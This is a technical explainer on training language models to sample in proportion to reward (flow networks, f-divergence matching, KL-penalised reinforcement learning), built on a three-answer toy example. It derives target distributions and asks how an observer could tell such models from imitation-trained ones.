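# Language models trained to sample in proportion to reward, and how to tell them from imitation-trained models

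## Background: imitation, reward maximisation and sampling in proportion to reward

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next, draws one at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until it draws a stop symbol. Developers train such models in stages. In pretraining, and later in supervised fine-tuning, they raise the probability of existing text. In reinforcement learning, they have the model write its own responses, grade each one with a number called the reward, and adjust the model according to the rewards.

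Most reinforcement learning trains a model to get the highest possible average reward. A smaller family of methods trains it to produce each response with a frequency that depends on the response's reward, so that good responses come up often, weaker ones seldom, and two equally good responses both keep coming up. This family includes generative flow networks, distribution-matching fine-tuning and training objectives built on f-divergences. If the training works, the model's output frequencies should carry information about the reward. It is harder to say whether an outsider could distinguish such a model from one trained only to imitate human text, and the answer depends on exactly what each kind of training aims at.

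### A model as a distribution over responses

For a given prompt, a language model assigns each possible response a probability, which is the product of the next-token probabilities along the response. The probabilities of all possible responses sum to one. This distribution is the model's policy, and π(y) is the probability of response y. The reference model, π₀, is the same model before reward training. The log-ratio, log(π(y)/π₀(y)), measures how much reward training has raised or lowered the probability of y.

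A toy case is enough for most of what follows. A question has three possible answers, A, B and C, to which the reference model gives probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A and B are both right and earn reward 1; C is wrong and earns 0. (Think of "name a prime factor of 15", with 3, 5 and 9 as the answers.)

In the toy case each answer is a single response. In practice, many different responses can end in the same answer, and the probability of that answer is the sum of their probabilities.

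### Three training aims

Imitation training raises the probability of example responses. The standard method, maximum likelihood, aims to find the model that gives the examples the highest average log-probability. Suppose 100 people answer the question, and 50 say A, 20 say B and 30 say C. The maximum-likelihood model assigns these answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. These match how often people gave each answer, including any wrong answers, and don't depend on the rewards.

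Reward maximisation means finding the policy with the highest expected reward, the sum of π(y)·r(y) over all responses y. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that, without any restraint, the optimal policy puts all its probability on one response if that response is the best. If several responses tie for the highest reward, it puts probability only on those, and any split among them gives the same expected reward. In the toy case, the policies (0.5, 0.5, 0), (0.99, 0.01, 0) and (1, 0, 0) all score 1.

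Reward maximisation leaves the split between A and B to chance. A simple policy-gradient algorithm samples a response and pushes its log-probability up or down by its reward minus the average reward. At the reference model the average reward is 0.9, so A and B each get a push of +0.1 and C gets −0.9. Once the model stops producing C, the average is 1, the pushes on A and B are zero, and the reward no longer changes their ratio. Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023) made the same point in *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models* about a model that should print random whole numbers. If every valid number earns the same reward, the expected gradient is zero, and the model keeps any uneven preferences among those numbers that it had from pretraining.

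Reward-proportional sampling removes that freedom by training the policy towards a single target distribution. This distribution fixes the probabilities of A and B, so a model that gives A a probability of 0.99 has made an error even though all its answers are right. However, "in proportion to reward" has at least three meanings in the literature.

### What "in proportion to reward" can mean

Sampling in proportion to reward literally means that the probability of y is R(y)/Z. Z, the partition function, is the sum of all the rewards, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (Bengio, Jain and colleagues, 2021), which introduced generative flow networks, uses this definition. It gives the toy answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The definition requires rewards that are never negative,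 and adding the same constant to every reward can change the probabilities. In the toy example, adding 1 to every reward raises C's probability from 0 to 0.2.

The exponential version makes the probability proportional to exp(r(y)/τ), where τ is the temperature. A small τ exaggerates differences in reward and gives a sharp target, while a large τ flattens them. Rewards can now be negative, and adding a constant to all of them doesn't change the target. With τ = 0.5, A and B each have weight e² ≈ 7.39 and C has weight 1, so the target probabilities are 0.468, 0.468 and 0.063.

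Many writers switch between sampling in proportion to reward and sampling in proportion to the exponential of reward without saying so. Sungsoo Ahn's tutorial *Generative Flow Networks for ML Researchers* describes flow networks as sampling objects in proportion to their reward, but in its example a molecule with reward 4 appears about 7.4 times as often as one with reward 2. That ratio is e⁴/e², whereas sampling in proportion to the reward itself would give a ratio of 2.

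The third version also multiplies by the reference probability, giving π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/τ)/Z, the tilted reference distribution. For the toy question, the three weights are 0.6 × 7.39, 0.3 × 7.39 and 0.1 × 1, Z is about 6.75, and the target probabilities are 0.657, 0.328 and 0.015. A is still twice as likely as B, as it was under the reference distribution, because the two have the same reward. *Newton Matching for Generative Modeling* (2026) treats the second version, with a constant in front of the exponential, as sampling from the reward alone, and the third, with a base model's distribution in front, as fine-tuning that model.

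| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Imitation of the 100 people | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reward maximisation | any share | the rest | 0 |
| Proportional to R | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Proportional to exp(r/τ), τ = 0.5 | 0.468 | 0.468 | 0.063 |
| Tilted reference, τ = 0.5 | 0.657 | 0.328 | 0.015 |

The reference factor matters a great deal for text, because most strings of tokens are rubbish and the plain exponential gives each of them the same weight as C. Under the plain exponential, adding a thousand more wrong answers to the toy question cuts the joint share of A and B from 94% to under 2%. The tilted reference hardly changes, provided the reference model already gave those thousand strings almost no probability. When many texts lead to the same answer and the reward depends only on that answer, the plain exponential favours answers that can be phrased in more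 ways. The tilted reference instead reweights each answer's total probability under the reference model by the same exponential factor it applies to a single response.

Language-model work has mostly settled on the tilted version. *FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) starts from the exponential alone, then adds the reference model before training anything. In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the reference model. Korbak and colleagues showed that the exact optimum of this penalised objective is the tilted reference distribution, with the size of the penalty as its temperature. Maximising reward under the penalty therefore has, in theory, the same target as matching that distribution. However, *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) points out that some reasoning-model training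 sets the penalty to zero, which makes the objective plain reward maximisation.

A common special case has rewards of only 0 and 1 and a temperature close to zero. In this limit, wrong responses have zero probability and right ones keep their relative proportions from the reference model, giving 0.667, 0.333 and 0 in the toy case. Kruszewski and colleagues use this limit as their target for mathematical proofs, with a proof checker assigning the rewards. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) uses it to study rare misbehaviour. Its target is a model's own distribution restricted to responses that show some behaviour, such as swearing, and it compares flow-network training, f-divergence training and plain supervised fine-tuning as ways of reaching that target.

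The symbol β means the temperature in some papers and its inverse in others. Korbak and colleagues, like many others, write exp(r/β), where β is the temperature. Zhu and colleagues write exp(βr) and set β = 15, which is a temperature of about 0.067. Bengio and colleagues raise the reward to the power β, with β = 4 in one experiment, so their β is also an inverse temperature, but it acts on the logarithm of the reward. *Newton Matching* uses τ for an inverse temperature. From here on, τ always divides the reward, so a small τ means a sharp target. This τ differs from the "temperature" setting that users adjust when they generate text, which rescales one next-token distribution at a time. Hu and colleagues note that rescaling token by token only approximates a change of temperature over whole responses.

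### Measuring the distance to a target

Training towards a target needs some measure of how far away the policy still is. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and it comes in two directions. With p for the target:

forward KL: KL(p ‖ π) = Σ p(y) · log( p(y)/π(y) )

reverse KL: KL(π ‖ p) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y)/p(y) )

Forward and reverse KL are both zero when the policy equals the target and positive otherwise. Forward KL averages over responses from the target, so it is large when the policy rarely produces responses that the target produces often. Reverse KL averages over the policy's own responses, so it is large when the policy often produces responses that are rare under the target. Xun and colleagues call the properties these measure coverage and realism, respectively.

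When the target is the tilted reference (0.657, 0.328, 0.015), forward KL penalises collapse more heavily than reverse KL does, but penalises leftover errors less. A policy that has nearly collapsed onto A, with probabilities 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, has a forward KL of 0.89 and a reverse KL of 0.35, using natural logarithms. The untouched reference model, which still gives C too much probability, has a forward KL of 0.06 and a reverse KL of 0.11. A policy that never produced B would have an infinite forward KL but a reverse KL of only 0.42. Xun and colleagues avoid the infinity by capping what any single response can contribute.

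Imitation training by maximum likelihood is equivalent to minimising the forward KL from the distribution of the examples to the policy, because the expected negative log-likelihood and the KL differ only by the entropy of the examples, which training cannot change. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) proves this for supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty instead minimises the reverse KL to the tilted reference.

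Whether training preserves variety depends on what the target contains as well as on the direction of the KL divergence. People often conclude that forward KL preserves variety and reverse KL destroys it. Kruszewski and colleagues make a version of that argument, saying that reasoning models lose diversity because reverse KL is fairly indifferent to whole regions of the target that the policy misses. The argument has force for real training runs. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, show the effect of the target by analysing a model that mixes an old behaviour with a new one. Forward-KL training on examples of the new behaviour alone drives the share of the old one to zero, since the examples never contain it, while reverse-KL training towards a target that includes both behaviours keeps both.

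Forward and reverse KL are two members of a larger class. An f-divergence starts from any convex function f with f(1) = 0 and averages it over the ratio of the two distributions:

D_f(π ‖ p) = Σ p(y) · f( π(y)/p(y) )

(An extra term handles responses to which the target gives zero probability.) Choosing f(t) = −log t gives the forward KL, and f(t) = t·log t gives the reverse KL. Choosing f(t) = ½|1 − t| gives the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. It is 0.09 for the untouched reference model and 0.32 for the collapsed one. The class also includes the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric compromise between the two KLs. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) shows how to train a language model on any divergence in the class, and stresses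 that the target and the divergence are separate choices. If the model can represent the target exactly, every one of these divergences is smallest when the model matches the target. If it can't, which model comes closest to the target depends on the divergence.

Their method is a lot like ordinary policy gradient. The algorithm samples responses from the model and raises or lowers the probability of each, but it uses a weight that depends on the ratio of π(y) to p(y) instead of the raw reward. For forward KL, the weight is p(y)/π(y). In the collapsed policy above, a sampled A gets a weight of about 0.67 and a sampled B gets about 33, whereas under plain reward maximisation both would get a reward of 1. The larger weight on under-produced responses moves the ratio of A to B back towards two to one.

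### Where the methods came from

Two groups developed the idea at about the same time while working on different problems. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, wanted to control statistics across a model's whole output, such as making a model always write about sports and mention a female character in half of its texts. A reward that scores each text separately can't specify that proportion, so they searched for the distribution that meets the conditions and is as close as possible to the original model in KL divergence. With conditions such as the one-half rule, the solution is a tilted reference distribution, the original probability times the exponential of a weighted sum of features.

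They then trained a model towards that target with forward KL. The algorithm draws texts from a stand-in distribution and gives more weight to those the stand-in produces less often than the target does. They note in a footnote that if the stand-in were the target itself, the procedure would be standard supervised training on an endless supply of fresh examples. This makes the methods harder to tell apart, because imitation and distribution matching can share the same update and differ only in where the examples come from.

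The other problem was drug discovery. Bengio and colleagues wanted batches of candidate molecules to send for testing, with a reward that estimated how strongly each molecule binds to a protein. The estimate was easy to compute but unreliable, so a batch of near-copies of the top scorer would have been risky. In their experiment, the 1,000 best molecules from the flow network had an average pairwise similarity of 0.44, against 0.62 for those from PPO, a standard reward-maximising algorithm. Bengio and colleagues credit Buesing and others (2019) with stating the aim of sampling in proportion to reward, for problems where there is only one way to build each object.

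Molecules break that condition because the same pieces can be attached in many orders. If a method treats every building sequence as a separate object, it gives a molecule with n possible sequences n times too much weight, and large molecules dominate the samples. A flow network avoids this by treating construction like water running through pipes. An amount Z enters at the empty molecule, splits at each building step, and merges wherever two sequences reach the same partial molecule. The amount leaving at each finished molecule x must be R(x). If a policy chooses each step in proportion to the flow through it, it produces x with probability R(x)/Z, however many sequences lead there.

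### The trajectory balance loss, term by term

A year later, *Trajectory balance* (Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues, 2022) introduced the loss used to apply flow networks to language models. A trajectory is the sequence of steps that builds an object x from an empty start. If the flows are right, two ways of computing the flow along a trajectory must agree. The forward calculation is Z times the product of the policy's probabilities for each step. The backward calculation is R(x) times the share of x's flow that came through this trajectory, which is computed from a second set of probabilities called the backward policy. The loss is the squared logarithm of the ratio of the two results, so it is zero when they agree.

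Text makes this simpler. A string has only one building sequence, one token after another from left to right, so the backward share is always 1 and drops out:

loss(y) = ( log Z + log π(y) − log R(y) )²

Here R(y) can be any positive weight, and putting in the weight of the tilted reference, π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/τ), gives the form that language-model papers use, up to scaling:

loss(y) = ( log Z + log π(y) − log π₀(y) − r(y)/τ )²

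Training adjusts log π(y), the sum of the model's next-token log-probabilities along the response. The frozen reference model supplies log π₀(y), and the grader supplies r(y), which τ rescales. Nobody can add up the weights of all possible responses, so the method learns log Z as a single number for each prompt. Zhu and colleagues use a small extra network to estimate it from the model's internal representation of the prompt.

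In the toy case, the correct log Z is log 6.75, about 1.91. Before training, π equals π₀, so the two middle terms cancel. The bracket is 1.91 − 2 = −0.09 for A and B and 1.91 for C, giving squared losses of 0.008 for A and B and 3.65 for C. Training therefore mainly lowers the probability of C, which is too high, while the probabilities of A and B need to rise slightly. At the target (0.657, 0.328, 0.015), all three brackets are zero.

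For the collapsed policy (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the same formula gives a bracket of +0.40 for A, so the loss pushes A's probability down even though A is a correct answer with full reward. The bracket for B is −3.49, so the loss pushes B's probability up strongly. Reward maximisation has no counterpart to either push.

Whitammer and colleagues proved that if the loss is zero on every trajectory, the policy samples exactly in proportion to R. Real training stops at a small positive loss, however, and *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* (2026) examines when a small loss guarantees a distribution close to the target. Whitammer and colleagues' proof also requires positive rewards. Under the literal meaning of "proportional", answer C's reward of 0 would put log 0 into the formula, so implementers have to add a small constant. The exponential form avoids this problem.

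Zhu and colleagues prove in *FlowRL* that when the responses come from the model being trained, the expected gradient of this loss points in the same direction as that of the reverse KL. The advantage of the squared form is that it is also valid for responses from any other source that covers all the possibilities, including stored responses from earlier in training. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025) uses this to have many machines generate responses while another trains on the stored ones.

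The unknown Z also cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt. Where the loss is zero, the difference between their log-ratios equals the difference between their rewards, divided by τ. For A and C, the log-ratios are 0.09 and −1.91, which differ by 2, and the reward gap of 1 divided by τ = 0.5 is also 2. *FlowBalance* (2026) states this property for its own version of the loss.

That comparison needs the reference model, which someone examining only the finished model may not have. Suppose they ask the question many times and get A about two thirds of the time, B about one third and C almost never. Reward-proportional training with a low temperature would produce this result, but so would reward maximisation that happened to remove C without changing the ratio of A to B, or faithful imitation of a crowd that answers the question well. These frequencies alone therefore can't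 identify the training method, which leaves open which differences between the methods can still be detected after training.

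## Theory: the output frequencies each objective asks for

The ideal result of a training method is the set of output frequencies a policy would have if it optimised the objective perfectly. If two methods have the same ideal result, they can be told apart only by how real training falls short of it. For most objectives, a few lines of algebra are enough to find the ideal result. For reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the algebra shows why it is the tilted reference distribution.

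### Why the KL penalty leads to the tilted reference distribution

The penalised objective is the expected reward minus τ times the reverse KL between the policy and the reference model:

J(π) = Σ π(y)·r(y) − τ · Σ π(y)·log( π(y)/π₀(y) )

Both sums average over the policy's own responses, so they combine into one:

J(π) = −τ · Σ π(y) · [ log π(y) − log π₀(y) − r(y)/τ ]

The last two terms in the bracket are minus the logarithm of π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/τ). That weight equals Z·p(y), where p is the tilted reference distribution and Z its partition function. The policy's probabilities sum to one, so log Z comes out of the sum:

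J(π) = τ·log Z − τ·KL(π ‖ p)

Z depends on the reference model, the rewards and τ, but not on the policy. Training can therefore change only the KL term, which is zero when π = p and positive otherwise, so the tilted reference distribution p is the only optimum. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) give this derivation in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*.

In the three-answer example with τ = 0.5, the target (0.657, 0.328, 0.015) has an expected reward of 0.985 and a penalty of 0.030, for a score of 0.955. This equals 0.5 × log 6.75, as the formula requires. The reference model scores 0.900 without any training. A policy that always answers A has an expected reward of 1, but its penalty is 0.255, so it scores 0.745, which is worse than the reference model.

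*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same optimum by setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero. Only at the target is the penalised reward, r(y) − τ·log(π(y)/π₀(y)), the same for every response. In the example it is 0.955 for A, B and C. For the collapsed policy (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) it is 0.75 for A, 2.70 for B and 1.15 for C, so training moves probability from A towards B, as the trajectory balance loss does.

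Penalised reinforcement learning and distribution matching have the same target, so output frequencies that follow the reward are not evidence that a model's developers used a flow network or an f-divergence.

### The Bayesian reading

Korbak and colleagues read the target formula as Bayes' rule, the rule for updating beliefs on evidence. The reference model is the prior, exp(r(y)/τ) is the strength of the evidence for each response, and the target is the posterior. If r(y) is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, then at τ = 1 the target is the distribution of the reference model's texts given that they are inoffensive. In the three-answer example, the odds of a right answer start at 9 to 1, and with τ = 0.5 the reward multiplies them by e² ≈ 7.4, to 66.5 to 1. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) explains that a weak penalty corresponds to nearly conclusive evidence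 and a strong one to a modest update.

The reading separates choosing a target from approximating it. Training can fail because the target poorly describes what developers want, or because the model never reaches a good target. Much of the disagreement about why reinforcement learning reduces variety is about which of these failures has happened.

Korbak and colleagues concede that their account leaves some observations unexplained. One is that, in a set of experiments on human feedback, expected reward rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model. Tilted distributions have this property when rewards under the reference model are normally distributed. If the standard deviation of those rewards is σ, the target's expected reward exceeds the reference model's by σ²/τ and its KL divergence from the reference is σ²/(2τ²), so the gain is σ times the square root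 of twice the divergence. The experimental result is therefore consistent with training passing through something like a series of tilted distributions, but other paths could produce the same curve.

Real training runs also stop before they reach the optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* notes that using an explicit KL penalty often gives much the same result as stopping once the policy has drifted a given distance. When a run stops early, the τ in the developers' settings may not describe the finished model well.

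### The two-response law and its signatures

Dividing one response's target probability by another's cancels Z, so for any two responses to the same prompt,

log( p(y₁)/p(y₂) ) = log( π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂) ) + ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) )/τ

This relation also holds when the trajectory balance loss reaches zero. It has two consequences that someone could look for in a trained model.

**Preserved ratios.** If two responses earn the same reward, the last term is zero, so their probability ratio is the same as under the reference model at every τ.

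Moving the reference term to the left-hand side of the law gives the log-ratio as a function of reward. Plotted against reward, the log-ratios for all responses to one prompt lie on a straight line with slope 1/τ. The slope is the same for every prompt, while the intercept, −log Z, varies.

The example shows both:

| τ | A | B | C | Ratio of A to B | Log-ratio of A minus log-ratio of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
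| 2 | 0.625 | 0.312 | 0.063 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.657 | 0.328 | 0.015 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.000005 | 2 | 10 |

Checking that the relationship is linear takes at least three reward levels, so suppose that B is only half right and earns 0.5. At τ = 0.5, the log-ratios of A, B and C become 0.32, −0.68 and −1.68. Each drop of 0.5 in reward lowers the log-ratio by 1, so the slope is 2, as the law predicts.

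Imitation of the 100 people from the earlier example shows neither pattern. It moves the ratio of A to B from 2 to 2.5 and gives the wrong answer C the highest log-ratio of the three (1.10, against −0.18 for A and −0.41 for B). However, developers often sample answers from the reference model itself, discard the wrong ones and fine-tune on the rest. This is also imitation training, but its target is (0.667, 0.333, 0), the same as for penalised reinforcement learning when τ is close to zero. Kruszewski and colleagues show that this kind of filtered fine-tuning is a special case of their forward-KL method in which the samples come from the fixed base model instead of the model in training.

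An entropy bonus, which is an extra reward for spreading probability widely, also changes the ratios. GX-Chen and colleagues show that with a KL coefficient τ and an entropy coefficient η, the target is proportional to π₀(y)^(τ/(τ+η)) · exp(r(y)/(τ+η)). If both coefficients are 0.25, the slope is the same as for τ = 0.5 with no bonus, but the ratio of A to B falls from 2 to √2, about 1.41. With an entropy bonus and no KL penalty, A and B become equally likely.

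### Small τ and collapse by construction

When τ is small, the line is too steep to observe in samples. For example, two responses might have equal reference probability and rewards that differ by 0.1. At τ = 0.001, a value GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, the target makes the higher-reward response e¹⁰⁰ (about 2.7 × 10⁴³) times as likely as the other. The relation between frequency and reward still holds exactly, but no one could draw enough samples to see the lower-reward response even once.

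More generally, a response that was as likely as the best one before training will appear in N samples only if its reward is within about τ·log N of the best. For a million samples at τ = 0.001, that gap is 0.014. Among responses whose rewards differ by more than this, only the best would appear in the samples, as with plain reward maximisation. Someone with access to the model's probabilities could compute them for the missing responses, but a model trained on its own samples receives no direct correction on responses it never produces.

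This arithmetic is the first half of GX-Chen and colleagues' argument that ordinary objectives make collapse optimal by construction. They informally call an optimum "multimodal" if it gives high probability to all high-reward responses, and they find that under common settings the optimum often isn't multimodal, even with unlimited computing power and perfect optimisation. When rewards vary and τ is small, the top-scoring response or group of responses gets nearly all the probability. Even a kind of answer that the reference model produces once in a billion attempts would then dominate the target distribution if its reward were 0.1 higher than the rest.

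Equal rewards are the usual case in mathematics, where every correct answer earns 1. The problem is that the target then preserves the reference model's ratio between correct answers. If the reference model uses one correct method a thousand times as often as another, so does the target, and lowering τ does not change that ratio.

When the rarer response also earns more, the target favours it only if τ is below the reward gap divided by the gap in reference log-probability. GX-Chen and colleagues test this with two groups of responses that have rewards of 0.75 and 1.0 and reference log-probabilities of −4.05 and −5.95. The threshold is then τ ≈ 0.132, and in their simulation the preference changes between 0.15 and 0.10. In the three-answer example, raising B's reward to 1.1 gives a threshold of about 0.144. B is then 0.61 times as likely as A at τ = 0.5 and 1.36 times as likely at τ = 0.1,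 and A has practically vanished at τ = 0.001. A small bonus for brevity or formatting could have the same effect in a real reward.

In *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) extend the argument from single responses to strategies, meaning groups of responses that training tends to reinforce or suppress together. They prove that the optimum gives the best strategy an arbitrarily large share once its lead in reward, divided by the penalty coefficient, passes a finite threshold. The theorem covers both KL and Jensen–Shannon penalties, but it doesn't apply to strategies that tie in reward.

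The KL-penalised optimum can collapse in practice even if every action keeps a positive probability, because a probability can be positive and still be as small as e⁻¹⁰⁰. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows that this optimum gives every action a positive probability if the reference model does, and concludes that the policy cannot collapse, but the result only rules out probabilities of exactly zero.

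The small-τ half of GX-Chen and colleagues' argument is hard to dispute when rewards are finely graded, as those from a trained reward model are. The equal-reward half depends on what counts as collapse. If the reference model produces A twice as often as B, a target that keeps that ratio loses none of the model's variety. Kruszewski and colleagues choose that target because it is the closest to the base model of all the distributions that are always correct. GX-Chen and colleagues want correct answers to be about equally common, which is a stronger requirement that most reference models don't meet themselves.

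### What a different penalty changes

Forward KL is an obvious replacement for reverse KL because it has a reputation for preserving variety, but its effect depends on where it enters training. It can measure the distance between the policy and a fixed target, as in distribution matching. It can also replace the penalty for drifting from the reference model, in which case the new penalty, KL(π₀ ‖ π), changes the target itself.

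Only one part of this penalty depends on the policy, so the objective becomes the expected reward plus τ·Σ π₀(y)·log π(y). At the optimum, r(y) + τ·π₀(y)/π(y) must equal the same constant Λ for every response, which gives

π(y) = τ·π₀(y) / (Λ − r(y))

Λ is the value above the highest reward that makes the probabilities sum to one. A and B have equal rewards, so their denominators are equal and their ratio is still 2. Now π₀(y)/π(y) itself, rather than its logarithm, is linear in reward.

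At τ = 0.5 the three-answer target is (0.644, 0.322, 0.034), close to the tilted one. The two targets differ much more at small τ. For two equally likely responses with a reward gap of 0.1 and τ = 0.001, this target makes the better one about 200 times as likely as the other, while the tilted target makes it 2.7 × 10⁴³ times as likely. An observer could measure a ratio of 200 with a few thousand samples. By GX-Chen and colleagues' standard it is still collapse, since one response has 99.5% of the probability. They also prove that the gradient of this objective is not, in general, a forward-KL gradient towards any fixed target, so the usual intuitions about forward KL don't apply.

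*Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives the general rule. For a penalty D_f(π ‖ π₀) of strength τ, the reward equals τ·f′(π(y)/π₀(y)) plus a constant, where f′ is the derivative of the function that defines the divergence. For reverse KL, f′ is a logarithm plus a constant, which gives the straight line. For forward KL, f′ is −1 divided by the ratio, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence gives a third curve. The rule requires an invertible f′ that is undefined at zero, which excludes total variation. Wherever the rule applies, outputs with equal rewards have equal ratios π(y)/π₀(y), so preserved ratios are a much more general mark than the straight line, which appears only with reverse KL.

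*The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) argues that the type of divergence is the key to preserving diversity. It reports that forward-KL and Jensen–Shannon penalties beat the GRPO algorithm both on single attempts and on the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. But the method also applies the penalty and the reward to different prompts. The loss contains only the divergence on prompts that the starting model already handles well, and only the reward on harder ones. We therefore can't tell from the gain over GRPO how much the divergence alone contributed.

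GRPO, which many developers use to train reasoning models, departs from the exponential formula. It samples a group of responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. It also has a penalty that its designers meant as an estimate of the reverse KL. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, show that at a stable policy this penalty acts like the forward KL (which they call "reverse"), and that normalising the reward changes the target further. Restoring the exponential formula requires undoing both.

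The effect is large even in the toy case. With a penalty coefficient of 0.04, a library default cited in the paper, the large-group formula gives C a probability of about 0.0016%. The tilted reference distribution with τ = 0.04 would give it a probability of about 1 in 650 billion. A and B keep their ratio of 2 in both cases.

Small details of code can have similar effects. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) warns that differentiating an estimate of the KL usually doesn't give the gradient of the KL. According to *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), subtracting the plain log-ratio from the reward gives the correct gradient on average, while putting the same log-ratio directly into the loss is equivalent to having no penalty. So two developers who both report a "KL penalty of 0.01" may be training towards different targets, and one may have no unique target.

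### MARA: changing the reward to equalise good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues' own remedy keeps the reverse-KL penalty and changes the reward. Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, or MARA, first sets a threshold for what counts as a good response. It then chooses an anchor z, the good response with the highest reference probability. Rewards below the threshold stay as they are, and every good response y receives

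r(z) + τ·( log π₀(z) − log π₀(y) )

The bonus is larger for responses that the reference model produces less often. In the tilted formula, the bonus exactly cancels the factor π₀(y), so every good response has the same weight, π₀(z)·exp(r(z)/τ).

In the example, A is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1. At τ = 0.5, B's reward rises to 1 + 0.5·log 2, about 1.35. The target becomes (0.494, 0.494, 0.011), so the ratio of A to B is 1. A MARA-trained model that reached its target would therefore fail a test for preserved ratios. It would also show no slope among the good answers, because every response above the threshold has the same probability whatever its original reward. Among these responses, the log-ratio would fall by exactly as much as the reference log-probability rises.

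MARA's target gives every correct response the same probability, so a correct answer with a thousand acceptable phrasings gets a hundred times as much probability as one with ten. A strange but correct response also gets as much probability as a natural one, which brings back part of the problem the reference factor was there to solve. In practice, the algorithm chooses its anchor from a batch of the model's own samples, so the strangest responses rarely come up.

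Other methods have similar targets. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) shifts the training signal among correct responses until they are equally likely. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides each reward by the current probability of the outcome, which makes the probability of each outcome proportional to its reward.

### When the model misses the target

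All of this describes perfect optimisation. When the model cannot represent the target, the divergence used for fitting determines which errors remain.

Suppose a model cannot tell B from C, so it must give them the same probability. The target at τ = 0.5 is still (0.657, 0.328, 0.015). The best fit by forward KL is (0.657, 0.172, 0.172), which produces a fair amount of B but is wrong 17% of the time. The best fit by reverse KL is (0.825, 0.088, 0.088), which is wrong half as often but produces B much less often than the target does. The two fits are further apart at τ = 0.1, where forward KL gives (0.667, 0.167, 0.167) and reverse KL gives (0.996, 0.002, 0.002). A is twice as frequent as B in the target, but about 500 times as frequent in the reverse-KL fit.

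Go and colleagues found the same trade-off in experiments with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019 with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Reverse KL tended to satisfy the preference best but with the least variety, while forward KL tended to satisfy it least well but with the most variety. The Jensen–Shannon divergence fell between them and was often the best compromise. In one test, the model could represent the target exactly. Reverse KL still lost variety early in training, but then recovered and covered the rest of the target. Forward KL lagged behind because its large weights on rarely produced responses made the training signal noisy.

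That recovery supports GX-Chen and colleagues, who argue that large models are flexible enough for the target to matter more than the direction of the KL. Kruszewski and colleagues instead blame how the model is fitted to the target. They note that as τ shrinks, the reward term dominates the reverse-KL gradient, so training behaves increasingly like plain reward maximisation even when the target is diverse. The formula J(π) = τ·log Z − τ·KL(π ‖ p) shows how weak the incentive to match the target becomes. At τ = 0.001, the best possible score in the example is 0.9999, and a policy that always answers A scores 0.9995. Even a fully flexible model would gain only 0.0004 by matching the target, a difference that sampling noise could easily hide. Flow-network training has the same problem when the model trains on its own samples, because its loss then has the same average gradient as reverse KL.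 *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) makes this objection to FlowRL.

The two explanations predict different outcomes when rewards are exactly equal. If training reaches the tilted target, A should remain twice as common as B, however small τ is, so the target cannot be the cause if A ends up a hundred times as common. In most of GX-Chen and colleagues' own runs on a task with two equally rewarded numbers, the model ended up producing only one of them. Preserved ratios would explain this only if the reference model had almost never produced the other number.

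## Theory: what an observer can infer from those frequencies

So far we have derived output frequencies from a known training objective. An observer instead starts with a finished model and wants to know whether its output frequencies follow a reward, and whether that tells them anything about how its developers trained it. How much they can infer depends on what they have access to.

### Four levels of access

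At the lowest level of access, an observer can only sample from the model. They can send it the same prompt many times and count the responses, as any chatbot user could. With enough samples, the frequencies of the common responses approach their probabilities, but they don't show what training changed.

The three-answer example shows how this can mislead an observer. Suppose people choose each answer with probability proportional to exp(r/0.5), which is how researchers often model people who make more mistakes when options are close in value. A model that imitates these people perfectly gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.468, 0.468 and 0.063. These are exactly the probabilities in the plain exponential target, even though the model's training used no reward.

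An observer who can also sample the reference model can estimate log-ratios. For this imitator they are −0.25, 0.45 and −0.46. A and B have equal rewards but different log-ratios, which rules out the tilted reference distribution as the source of the frequencies. (A flow network trained on the plain exponential would produce the same numbers, so that possibility stays open.)

Exact probabilities remove the sampling error and cover responses too rare to appear in samples. An observer who also has a candidate reward, such as an answer key, can check whether the log-ratios follow it.

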